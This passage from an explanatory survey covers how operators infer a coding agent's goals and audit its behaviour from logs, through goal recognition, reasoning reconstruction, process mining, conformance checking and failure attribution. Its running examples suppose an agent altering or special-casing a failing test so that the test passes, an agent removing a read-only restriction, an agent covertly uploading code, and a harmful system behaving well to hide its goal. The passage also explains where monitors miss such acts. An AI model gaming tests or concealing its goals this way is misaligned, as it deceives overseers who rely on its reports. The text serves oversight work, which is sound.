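| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, nearly matched the landmark method when given all the actions. Its lead with only 10% of them is less impressive than it looks, because it named almost five goals per problem, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly improved with ten times as much evidence, and seems to have judged goals mostly by how plausible they sounded.

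GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's leading model when the researchers ran the tests. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS-20B wrote far more before answering, about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem compared with roughly 1,200 for GPT-5.4. But length alone is not enough, since Qwen wrote even more and often returned an empty or meaningless answer.

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for the block-stacking problems and found several kinds of failure:

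- GPT-4o gave reasons that contradicted its own scores. In one case it claimed that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did.
- GPT-5.4 often committed to one goal too early. In one problem it had narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. In another it could see every action and still worked out the final stack incorrectly.
- GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a half-finished stack for the finished one.
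- Qwen sometimes declared the observed actions impossible and gave no answer. The prompt had not explained that some actions might be missing.
- All four models paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first.

The explanation came after the scores, so it could not have guided them. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning first and varying the order of the goals. An operator can do both, and can also show the model a growing share of the log to check whether its answer responds to the evidence. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than the ones in this test and may avoid many of these mistakes. A language model can also suggest goals that nobody put on the list, an advantage the scores don't measure.

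### Watson: reconstructing reasoning that nobody recorded

Sometimes the operator's question is about a single step, such as why the agent opened one file and ignored another. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, built a system for agents whose models answer without writing out any reasoning. It uses the stored prompt and output to reconstruct reasoning that could have connected them:

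1. Watson sets up a second copy of the model with the same settings.
2. It gives the copy the original prompt and the original output, and the copy fills in the reasoning between them. Many models can't fill a gap in this way. For those, Watson sends only the prompt, asks for step-by-step reasoning, and discards every attempt that ends in a different output.
3. It hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities shift. The parts that cause the largest shifts had the most influence on the original output.
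4. Another model compares each reconstruction with the most and least influential parts. Watson discards reconstructions that dwell on parts with little influence, and generates more until it has enough, which was at least ten in the experiments.
5. A further model summarises what the remaining reconstructions have in common.

In one case, AutoCodeRover, a program-repair agent, looked for a fault in the web framework Django and settled on a test file. The reconstructed reasoning repeatedly referred to that file. After a developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, the agent found the right file on its next attempt.

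The larger experiments gave weaker results. A second model wrote hints for the agents, either from the agent's answer alone or from the answer and Watson's reconstruction. AutoCodeRover found the faulty code in 75 of 103 tasks when the hints drew on the reconstruction, compared with 71 when they did not. Another agent, OpenHands, found it in 34 of 57 tasks with the reconstruction and 33 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

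Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's reconstructions with reasoning that a model had written. They ran Qwen3-8B on 374 multiple-choice questions, once with written reasoning and once without, and used Watson to reconstruct the reasoning for the run without it. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions, and for 212 of those (69%) a judging model found the written and reconstructed reasoning equivalent. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that where the two differed, as in the other 95, Watson's reconstruction may sometimes be more accurate, since written reasoning can be unfaithful, but the experiment could not test this.

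An operator should treat a reconstruction as a hypothesis. Watson keeps only reasoning that ends in what the agent did, but different reasoning can lead to the same action. Suppose an agent changes the expected value in the failing test. Watson might reconstruct its reasoning as "The specification has changed, so this value is out of date" or as "This is the quickest way to make the test pass." Both depend on the same lines of the prompt, so the check on influence could accept both. A reconstruction is most useful when it suggests something the operator can test, as it did in the Django case.

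### When the true goal is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals, and landmark scores only rank the goals on the same list. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes the true goal is on the list. This is always true in the paper's benchmarks, because the researchers choose the goal first and generate the actions from it, but an operator can't be sure that the list includes the agent's goal.

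The list of goals for the failing test left out special-casing. An agent that plans to special-case also needs to open the test file, to see which inputs it uses. Suppose special-casing has the same cost difference as altering the test, −2, and the prior of 0.1 for altering the test is split equally between the two goals. After the first three actions, each has a posterior of about 0.23, so the earlier figure of 0.47 for altering the test included probability that belonged to special-casing.

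A goal can have a high posterior even when no listed goal fits. If the cost differences were 8 for repairing and 10 for each of the other two goals, repairing would have a posterior of 0.97, although the agent had made many calls that a repair does not need. An operator should therefore look at the cost differences as well as the posteriors. If the differences are all large and positive, the agent was probably doing something that isn't on the list, or the action model is wrong.

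The list also allows for only one goal per run. Albrecht and Stone treat whether an observed agent's behaviour is fixed or can change as a separate question, and coding agents do change their behaviour. In most of the shortcut runs in Ghosh's experiments, the first version of the program lacked the special case, so the agent probably tried an honest repair first. A single posterior for such a run would mix evidence for two goals pursued at different times, so the operator may learn more by repeating the calculation after each failed test.

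### Agents that take detours

The formula allows for some wasted effort, but it still assumes that efficient plans are more likely than inefficient ones. Arghal and colleagues found a simple case in which a language model's detours were not random. They placed a key in some of their mazes, although there was no door to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. A recogniser with "open a door" on its list of possible goals would have counted each of those moves as evidence for that goal.

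A detour that serves none of the goals does less harm, but it can still distort the estimate. Suppose the agent with the failing test also checks how much disk space is free. This adds one call to every plan that contains all the observed actions. For altering the test, it also lowers the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't contain them all from 8 to 6, because the agent can now skip the disk check instead. The cost difference for altering the test rises from −2 to 1, while the other two rise by only 1. The posterior for repairing therefore rises from 0.51 to 0.57 and the posterior for altering the test falls from 0.47 to 0.40, even though the agent has done nothing new to either file. If the agent adds more such actions, the posteriors gradually move back towards their original values. Operators can reduce this effect by removing plainly irrelevant actions before the calculation.

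The formula also treats much of what a coding agent does as a detour, because Ramírez and Geffner assume that both the agent and the observer know the complete starting state. An agent with that knowledge would never need to list a folder or read a file. Unless the operator adds rules such as "the agent must open a file before editing it", the planner will treat every step taken only to gather information as unnecessary.

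### Shared paths and hidden actions

Even a perfectly efficient agent gives nothing away while it is on a path that two goals share. If goals $G_1$ and $G_2$ have the same cost difference, the observed actions are equally likely under both, and Bayes' rule reduces to

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid O)}{P(G_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

The operator knows exactly as much about the choice between them as before the run began.

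*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a simulated flat. A resident drank two beers on the sofa and then walked to the bathroom. After four steps of the walk, the planner-based methods gave taking a shower and using the toilet a probability of 0.495 each. At the fifth step the resident reached the toilet, and the probability of using it rose to 0.73. The planner couldn't use the beers as evidence, as most people would, because drinking beer is not a necessary step towards using a toilet. When Wilken and colleagues removed the 28 earlier actions from the record, the two goals were still tied, at 0.491 each.

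Recognisers that learn from past examples can pick up such links. Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020), in *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, simulated bank customers who always opened a savings account before buying a house. The purchase did not require an account, so a planner had no basis for connecting the two, but a trained program could learn the connection. Even a trained program can't distinguish two goals while the actions toward them are the same. Borrajo and colleagues also built pairs of tall block towers that differed only in the top block, with one tower the goal in 80% of cases. Until the last block was placed, no recogniser could do better than guess the more common tower.

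Whether the agent repairs the program or only adds a special case for the test, it runs the test, reads both files, edits the program and reruns the test. Only the text of the edit differs. If the recorder leaves out tool arguments, the two runs look the same in the log, and the posterior over the agent's goal stays at the prior however long the run is.

Hidden actions cause the same problem. The methods in this section can work when actions are missing, and they have been tested on logs with up to 90% missing. But those benchmarks remove actions at random, whereas the actions missing from an agent's trajectory are usually inside scripts. If the agent alters the test by running a script called fix.py, the log may contain 95% of its actions but not the one that would identify the goal.

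Different goals sometimes lead to the same actions throughout a run. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a harmful goal could behave well whenever good behaviour served that goal. An operator can sometimes distinguish the goals by changing the situation, for example by making the test file read-only and running the task again. If the agent then tries to remove the restriction, the operator has evidence about its goal that the first log could not provide. If it repairs the program instead, the first run is still ambiguous, since the agent may have made the repair only because it could not edit the test file.

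## Building a model of how an agent works from many runs

The log of a single run may fit several goals equally well. With the logs of a hundred runs, an operator can examine what the agent usually does and how often it skips a step it should take. Process discovery uses many logs to build a model of the usual order of steps. Conformance checking measures how far a run departs from a model or a rule.

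Both methods come from process mining, a field that developed around the records of business software. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's original promise as reconstructing the real process rather than the one in the manual. For example, a purchasing manual may require approval before payment, while the payment system's log shows that clerks often pay first. According to *Revealing Inherent Concurrency in Event Data* (Kourani, Park and van der Aalst, 2025), an analyst needs at least three facts about each event: which case it belongs to, what activity took place, and when.

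Agent logs contain these facts, but rarely in a form that process-mining software can use. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Behavior Mining* that current tools for monitoring agents display one trace at a time, whereas process mining needs events sorted into a limited set of recurring activities. They propose an agent log format that follows XES, the established standard for business event logs, so that existing software can read it.

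### Preparing the logs

The operator first has to decide which events belong to one run. Vu and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one run, which assumes the user never changes the subject. If a user asks an agent to fix a test and then, in the same conversation, to write a press release, the resulting model will show writing press releases as a late stage of program repair. Counting every turn as a run is the opposite mistake, and it splits a long repair into fragments that seem to start in the middle.

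The runs should also be attempts at the same kind of task. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) groups conversations automatically by the similarity of their requests and steps. It favours making too many groups over too few, because splitting one task into two groups still gives two valid models, while merging two tasks gives a model that describes neither task correctly.

Next, the operator has to turn free-form commands into named activities. A coding agent may read a file in dozens of ways, and a model that treated each command as a separate activity would be unreadable. The table shows three ways to label four actions from a failing-test run:

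| Action in the log | By tool | By purpose | By purpose and file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat count.py` | run_command | read | read program |
| `sed -i … count.py` | run_command | edit | edit program |
| edit_file on `test_count.py` | edit_file | edit | edit test |
| `pytest test_count.py` | run_command | test | test |

Reading, editing and testing can all appear under the same tool name. The labels in the third column separate them, but an edit to the program has the same label as an edit to the test.

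Researchers usually combine automatic rules with judgement to label agents' actions. For their study of program-repair agents, Bouzenia and Pradel assigned known tools to eight categories automatically and sorted the remaining actions by hand, leaving out the about 8.3% that fitted no category. Liu and colleagues made an action's label depend on when it happens. Writing and running a new test counts as reproducing the fault before the first change to the program, and as validation afterwards. David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, avoid labelling by hand by grouping all model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. This works for a system with several specialised prompts, but would put every step of a single coding agent into one group.

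Wang and colleagues stress that logs with the same structure may still describe different things. For example, two agents can both have an activity called "test" even though one runs the full set of tests and the other runs a single file.

The last task is to put the events in order, which is harder when the agent works in parallel. Suppose an agent requests two files at once, and the harness reads the program from 0.0 to 0.3 seconds and the test from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Sorting by start time puts the program first, but sorting by end time puts the test first. Kourani and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice creates dependencies that do not exist. They treat one event as preceding another only if it ended before the other started. These two reads overlap, so neither precedes the other. Trace spans have a start time and a duration, so an operator who records them can apply this rule.

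### A hundred runs

An operator gives a coding agent 100 repair tasks and sorts its actions into four activities: read, edit, test and report. In 60 runs the agent reads, edits, tests and reports. In 25 it edits and tests a second time before reporting, and in 15 it reads, edits and reports without testing.

The simplest method of process discovery counts how often each activity comes directly after another:

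| Direct succession | Count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| read → edit | 100 | Once in every run |
| edit → test | 110 | 60 runs once, 25 runs twice |
| test → edit | 25 | The runs with a second edit |
| test → report | 85 | 60 + 25 |
| edit → report | 15 | The runs without a test |

Analysts draw this model as a directly-follows graph, with four boxes in a row for read, edit, test and report. Thick arrows lead from each box to the next, with counts of 100, 110 and 85. Thinner arrows lead from test back to edit, with a count of 25, and from edit past test to report, with a count of 15. The graph shows that the agent made 125 edits and tested straight after 110 of them, or 88%.

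The graph does not preserve whole runs, however. Here are two sets of 100 runs that produce exactly the same five counts:

| Sequence | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| read, edit, test, report | 60 | 75 |
| read, edit, test, edit, test, report | 25 | 10 |
| read, edit, report | 15 | 0 |
| read, edit, test, edit, report | 0 | 15 |

In 15 runs of the first set, the agent never ran a test. In the second set, it tested at least once in every run but left its last edit untested in 15 of them. An operator who sees only the graph can't tell which happened, and the two call for different remedies. The list of complete sequences, which process miners call variants, is therefore worth keeping next to the graph.

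Different labels would change the model again, even with the same logs. Suppose that in 10 of the 25 runs with a second edit, the agent made that edit to the test file. If the operator labels every edit "edit", the agent looks diligent, because the arrow from "test" back to "edit" seems to show it trying again after a failed repair. If the operator labels edits by file, the arrow splits into one to "edit program" with a count of 15 and one to "edit test" with a count of 10, which shows that 10 of the apparent second attempts were changes to the test.

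### Measuring how far a run departs from the model

Suppose the operator requires the order read, edit, test, report. To check a run against it, a program lines up the two sequences, leaving a gap wherever one has a step that the other lacks. This is called an alignment. For a run without a test, the best alignment is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | read | edit | (gap) | report |
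| Model | read | edit | test | report |

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) divides gaps into two kinds. A log-only move is a step the agent took that has no counterpart in the model, and a model-only move is a step in the model that the agent skipped. Every move has a penalty, and the best alignment has the lowest total. With a penalty of 1 for each gap and 0 for each match, this run's total is 1.

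A cost of 1 is serious in a run of three steps and trivial in a run of three hundred, so the usual fitness score divides it by the cost of the worst case, an alignment with no matches at all:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{cost with no matches}}.$$

With no matches, all three steps of the run are log-only moves and all four steps of the model are model-only moves. The denominator is therefore $3 + 4 = 7$, and the fitness is $1 - 1/7$, or about 0.86.

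The 25 runs in which the agent edited and tested twice score lower. Each has two log-only moves, and the denominator is $6 + 4 = 10$, so the fitness is 0.80. An operator who reviewed the lowest scores first would therefore see these runs before the 15 in which the agent never tested its work. The average over all 100 runs is 0.93, which looks reassuring.

This problem is worse for longer models. The formula gives a missing approval the same weight as a missing directory listing, so if a model has 50 steps and the agent performs all of them in order except an approval, the fitness is still $1 - 1/99$, or 0.99.

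One remedy is to penalize deviations that involve important steps more heavily. If the penalty for skipping the test is 10, fitness falls to 0.38 for the runs without a test and rises to 0.89 for the runs with two. But higher penalties don't help with the sequence read, edit, test, edit, report. It contains a test, so the alignment shows only one extra edit, and the fitness is 0.94 even though the agent never tested its final version.

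For a requirement like this, the operator is better off directly checking the rule that the agent must run a test after its last edit and before it reports. This rule flags exactly 15 runs in each of the two sets above. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks agents' tool calls this way. It adapts DECLARE, a 2007 framework in which analysts write constraints on the order of events instead of a complete model.

Published fitness scores may also not be comparable, because papers define fitness differently. In *M2-PALE* (2026), a model has perfect fitness only if it can replay every logged run from start to finish. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) instead defines fitness as the share of a run's steps that the model can replay. By that measure, the run without a test scores 2/3 against the required order, because the model accepts the read and the edit but not a report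 directly after an edit.

A model that allows almost anything can also easily achieve high fitness. Cho and colleagues ran three standard discovery programs on agent logs from ten datasets. The Inductive Miner, one of the three, produced models with a fitness of 1.00 on every dataset, but their precision was only 0.10 to 0.46. Precision falls when a model permits orders that never occur.

### State machines from twelve sets of agent logs

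Cho and colleagues' method turns a set of logs into a finite-state machine, a model that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another when a step occurs. The method first builds a tree in which runs share a branch for as long as their steps are identical. It then merges all points in the tree that the agent reached by the same activity, which leaves one state per activity plus a start state. Finally, it deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless that transition is the state's only exit.

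Applying this to the 100 runs above gives the directly-follows graph with a starting state added. The machine therefore also accepts sequences that never occurred, such as read, edit, test, edit, report.

On twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks, the method produced machines with between 7 and 43 states. The machines could replay at least 99.7% of steps on average in runs that were not used to build them. They also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of sequences made by shuffling real runs, which shows that they did not simply accept everything.

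The choice of labels also affected these models. The logs of one coding agent contained 175 different commands, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the machine had 6 states when they labelled messages by sender and type, and 18 when they also distinguished the tools. Finer labels barely changed the accuracy of failure prediction on eight of the twelve datasets. But an operator who wants to know about a particular action still needs a separate label for it.

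Cho and colleagues also tested whether the machines would reject real runs with small changes. The machines rejected at least 90% of runs with an inserted step and at least 93% of runs with two neighbouring steps swapped. Deleted steps, which are often what an operator most wants to find, were the hardest to detect, with rejection rates between 61% and 98%. The 100-run example shows why. Deleting the test from read, edit, test, report leaves read, edit, report, which the model accepts because the agent has done it before.

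Fitness alone also did not predict whether a run had succeeded. In random pairs of one failed run and one successful run, fitness ranked the failed run as more suspicious about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers made better predictions when they used the machine to organise other information, such as how often the agent visited each state, how many errors occurred there, and how unusual each transition was. This raised the figure to between 70% and 94%, depending on the dataset.

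### Frequent steps in two smaller studies

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) found an unexpected process in a simple calculator built from three agents: one to break up a formula, one to calculate and a manager to delegate the work. They ran it 290 times on the same input, $1 + 2 - 3 \times 4 / 5$, and labelled each event with the agent and the tool it used.

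In most runs, the manager called the arithmetic tools itself, although the developers had not explicitly given it any. If the labels had named only the tools and not the agent calling them, these runs would have shown just the expected multiplications and additions. The model built from the runs also showed that the calculating agent sometimes used a tool for evaluating parentheses, though the formula has none. According to the logs, the language model had added parentheses without being instructed to.

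The manager still made some tool calls after the researchers gave it an explicitly empty list of tools. It stopped when they also tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role. Process discovery suited this problem because the fault was in the specification and no single run would have shown how common the behaviour was. The experiment used one toy application with one input and an older model, so the frequencies are not evidence about other agents.

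Bouzenia and Pradel looked for recurring sequences of four actions in their 120 trajectories, which contain 2,822 iterations of reasoning, action and result. About 10 of each agent's 40 runs succeeded. RepairAgent alternated between attempting a fix and exploring or explaining the code in its successful runs, but often made several attempts at a fix in a row in its failed ones.

Repetition in RepairAgent's runs may be a result of hard tasks rather than a cause of failure, because the agent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches a limit of 40 iterations. Its failed runs averaged 40 iterations and its successful ones 22, so a hard task would produce more repetition even if the repetition did no harm. Bouzenia and Pradel say that their analysis does not establish causes.

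The same study shows why a model of one agent is a poor standard for judging another. RepairAgent's design requires a test after every fix, so an edit followed directly by a report in its log would be a violation. The same sequence would be expected for AutoCodeRover, whose normal workflow ends after applying the patch, without testing.

### Models that leave some steps unordered

A directly-follows graph can mislead when the order of two steps doesn't matter. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a cloud server. The agent must first create a private network, and can then create a switch and a security group in either order. It must create the security group before setting that group's access rules, and it can start the server only when the switch and the rules are both in place.

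Three orders satisfy these conditions, because the agent can create the switch before the security group, between the group and the rules, or after the rules. If the logs include the first two of these orders, a directly-follows graph will have an arrow from switch to security group and one back. It then looks as though the agent looped, although it performed each step only once in each run.

A partial order avoids this by listing only the necessary precedences and leaving the other pairs unordered. Li and colleagues infer one from many successful runs. For each candidate partial order, they calculate how probable the observed logs would be if agents chose mostly among the steps whose prerequisites were complete. Let $S_a$ be the number of remaining steps that depend on step $a$, directly or indirectly. The probability that an available step $a$ comes next is

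$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{(1+S_a)^{\beta}}{\sum_{a'} (1+S_{a'})^{\beta}} + \frac{\epsilon}{R},$$

where the sum covers the available steps, $R$ is the number of steps still to do, $\beta$ expresses how strongly agents favour steps that unlock others, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for disorder. A step whose prerequisites are incomplete gets only the last term.

After the agent has created the network, four steps remain, two of which are available. One step depends on the switch and two depend on the security group. With $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.04$, the agent next creates the switch with probability 0.39, creates the security group with probability 0.59, and sets the access rules with probability 0.01. If agents in the logs regularly set the rules at this point, that would be strong evidence against this partial order, and a different one would fit better.

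Li and colleagues report that their method recovers the true dependencies more accurately than standard process mining on cloud and scientific workflows. But it needs varied logs. If the agent always creates the switch first, the order of events can't show whether it had to. The method also suits tasks with stable dependencies. A debugging session has few of these, because each result may change what has to happen next.

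El Yadouni and Li infer dependencies between calls from the data the calls use, instead of from their order. They count one call as dependent on another only if it uses a value that could have come from no other source, such as a booking number that an earlier search returned. On 15,775 known dependencies in generated travel dialogues, 92.8% of the links their rule found were correct, and it found 94.3% of the true ones, for a combined score (F1) of about 0.94. A method based on how often one call directly followed another scored 0.71. They also use arguments to interpret repeated calls: slightly varied arguments that end in a successful call suggest retries, while clearly different arguments, such as one search for each song in a list, suggest separate pieces of work.

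This rule would miss an important link in the failing-test run. The test depends on the edit because it runs the file that the edit changed, but the test command contains no value from the edit. To establish the link, an operator would need a record of which process wrote the file and which read it.

### Rare steps, new versions and unwanted habits

Discovery methods simplify, usually by removing what is rare. Suppose that in one of the 100 runs, the agent uploaded the program to an outside server between editing and testing it. Cho and colleagues' filter would delete the transition from edit to upload, because it occurred once and the edit state has other exits. The upload state would remain in the diagram with no arrow leading to it. This filtering is sensible for a map of normal work, but an operator looking for misuse should keep a list of everything the filter removed and read those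 runs first.

Rare behaviour may also be missing from the sample. If the agent does something in 1% of runs, the chance that it never appears in 100 runs is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Fournier and colleagues calculate that an operator needs more than 298 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour at least once. The calculation assumes that future runs resemble the sampled ones, which is doubtful if users bring new kinds of task.

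Vu and colleagues note that the process can also change when the operator installs a new model or rewrites a prompt, even if the official procedure stays the same. The evidence on how much it changes is mixed. In three customer-service benchmarks, Cho and colleagues built a machine from one language model's runs and used it to replay another's. On average, it could replay between 96% and 99% of the steps, so the tools and instructions evidently determine much of their order. Predictions of failure transferred less well, with the average score falling from 0.88 within a model to 0.79 across models. All four models date from 2025, and their tasks left less freedom than open-ended coding does.

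An operator should therefore record the model and prompt version with every run and build a separate process model for each combination. Chance could easily explain a small difference between two process models, such as 15 of 100 runs skipping the test before an update and 20 of 100 skipping it afterwards. An increase from 15 to 30 would be hard to dismiss, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 90 comparisons.

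A more basic problem arises if the operator treats the discovered model as the standard. The graph of the 100 runs contains an arrow from edit to report, so all 100 runs fit it, including the 15 without a test. The manager's tool calls in the calculator would pass for the same reason. Yang, Wu and colleagues add that the same event label may refer to routine work in one organisation and a violation in another, so how often a step occurs doesn't show whether it is permitted.

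Fournier and colleagues tried to separate intended from accidental behaviour by using a language model to find the instruction behind a branch in the process. At this branch, the calculating agent did the addition after the division in some runs, and the manager did it in others. The language model identified an instruction that put addition after division, and detected that the instruction did not specify which agent should do the addition. This kind of check can find a gap in the instructions, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

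Vu and colleagues compared runs with a specification written beforehand, which avoids mistaking what agents usually do for what they are supposed to do. In a workshop, 18 practitioners used a simulated coffee shop staffed by four agents and produced 371 cases, some with failures the researchers had induced. Conformance checking revealed that the ordering agent had not calculated the total price, and that the barista agent had not estimated the preparation time and later remade an item. The study shows that standard software can find such departures in agent logs, but because some of the failures were staged, it does not show how often they occur in a real business.

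## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Conformance checking shows where a run left the expected path, but not which step made it fail. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. They usually look for the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome and, if several agents worked on the task, the agent responsible for that step.

The step at which a run went wrong may come long before anyone can see a problem. Suppose an agent is adding up a company's first-quarter revenue. At step 5 it reads a spreadsheet and notes March's revenue as 48,000 euros instead of 84,000. At step 40 it adds up the three months, and at step 52 an automatic check rejects the total, which is the first visible sign of failure. Every step after step 5 may be correct given the figure in the agent's notes.

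Researchers define the target step in slightly different ways, and the differences matter when a later step could have caught the error. Suppose a second agent, assigned to compare the notes with the spreadsheet, approves the wrong figure at step 30. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the earliest error whose correction would make the run succeed, which is step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, which would be step 30, because the system could still have recovered until then. An operator could reasonably want to fix both steps, but a benchmark that accepts only one would mark the other as wrong.

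### Reading the whole log

The simplest procedure is to give a language model the log and ask where the run went wrong. Most research on this problem builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper introducing it compares showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contains the error. According to figures cited by Chen and colleagues, the model given the whole log named the right agent in 51% to 54% of runs but the exact step in about 13%.

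Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. If the log of the revenue task includes the note "March: 48,000" but not the spreadsheet, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the figure or the spreadsheet was wrong. Chen and colleagues judged that, for this reason, developers could not reliably find the responsible step in at least 21% of the Who&When runs. They built their own benchmark of 220 failed runs with full inputs, tool results and system descriptions. A model that could search these logs found the exact step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when they removed the inputs and descriptions. In both cases the model also had the correct answer to the task, and without that answer its accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

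*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generates checks from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. Each check specifies when it applies and what must then be true. For example, after a shop's agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, a check recounts the options in the tool's response. AgentRx lists every violation with its evidence, and a language model uses the list to choose the first failure from which the run did not recover.

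The improvement depends on the kind of run. The last column below gives the best of several AgentRx settings for each test set, and the column before it gives the same model's accuracy without the checks:

| Test set | Runs | Median steps | Exact step, model alone | Exact step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 30% | 43% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80% | 83% |
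| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% |

A guess among three steps would be right about a third of the time, so the 83% is less impressive than it looks. Even the cheaper version of the checks costs about 18 cents per run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone. The checks can also draw attention to a symptom rather than the cause. In one web task, the lead agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned the rest of its work around the file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51, rather than to this mistake.

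### Following the data backwards

To find the cause of a wrong total, a person would probably start from the total and trace each number in it to its source. To do this with software, an operator needs a graph that links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. The log therefore has to include the contents of tool calls and their results, or otherwise record which data passed between steps.

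*DeFA*, the system by Deng and colleagues, builds such a graph in stages:

1. It links steps that belong together by convention, such as a tool request and its result.
2. A language model adds links wherever a later step used earlier content, such as a figure in a calculation.
3. The model marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task, then traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it.
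4. It compares the suspects and chooses the decisive one.

In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the system answered "five" at step 19 instead of the correct six. The ranking had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but at step 16 the assistant used the film just below it. The retrieved data were right and the final step only repeated the count, so DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had.

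Deng and colleagues ran DeFA and seven other methods with the same language models on the same runs, so these results are comparable. They used all of Who&When and 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026. With the model GLM-5.2, the results included:

| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When | Exact step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 63% | 18% | 70% |
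| Halving the log | 55% | 32% | 64% |
| AgentRx | 60% | 39% | 68% |
| DeFA | 72% | 53% | 80% |

Much of DeFA's lead comes from the links between errors and their effects. When Deng and colleagues withheld these links from the final comparison but kept the same candidates, accuracy on Who&When fell from 53% to 40%.

Accuracy on an operator's own logs will probably be below 80%. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so each failure has a known cause. An ordinary failure may have several. The Pro runs are also shorter. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17% of the time, though it still did better than the other methods.

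*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a chronological log into a graph for a person to inspect. The graph has one kind of node for tool calls and another for the data they use or produce. If a later call names a file, web address or identifier from an earlier result, the tool adds a definite link. If the two only share a value or a search term, it adds a possible link. A language model can also propose adding or changing possible links, but the tool rejects any proposal in which a call uses data that did not yet exist. It keeps the kinds of link distinct so that a user can see which ones are inferences.

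In one example, an agent calculated a frequency of light associated with a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the calls in order, with the intermediate results buried in the tools' responses. The graph showed that the agent calculated one quantity from several physical constants, then used it to calculate two energy shifts that the frequency depended on. If the frequency were wrong, an operator could check the two shifts first. Errors in both would suggest a problem with the shared quantity, while an error in only one would suggest a problem in how that shift was calculated.

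AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs to show where a poor run diverged from a good one, though not whether the divergence did any harm. Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 234 true links in ten logs to test the tool, but have not yet published accuracy figures. A link shows only that data passed from one step to another. Someone has to run the agent again to learn whether a different value would have changed the outcome.

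### Replaying the run with one step changed

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished log can't show whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want anyone who blames part of a run's history to test this by restoring the agent to that point, changing only that part and letting the agent continue.

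For the revenue task, the operator would restore the files and the conversation as they were just before step 5, insert the correct figure and let the agent finish. If the operator instead returned to step 39 and corrected only the conversation, a file the agent had saved in the meantime might still contain the wrong figure.

Replay requires more recorded information than the other procedures. The operator needs the exact messages the model received, the model's version and settings, and either a saved copy of the agent's machine or a way to rebuild it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt coding runs by repeating every recorded command and comparing each result with the original. This worked for 74% of the runs they tried. In the rest, the commands printed values that changed from one execution to the next.

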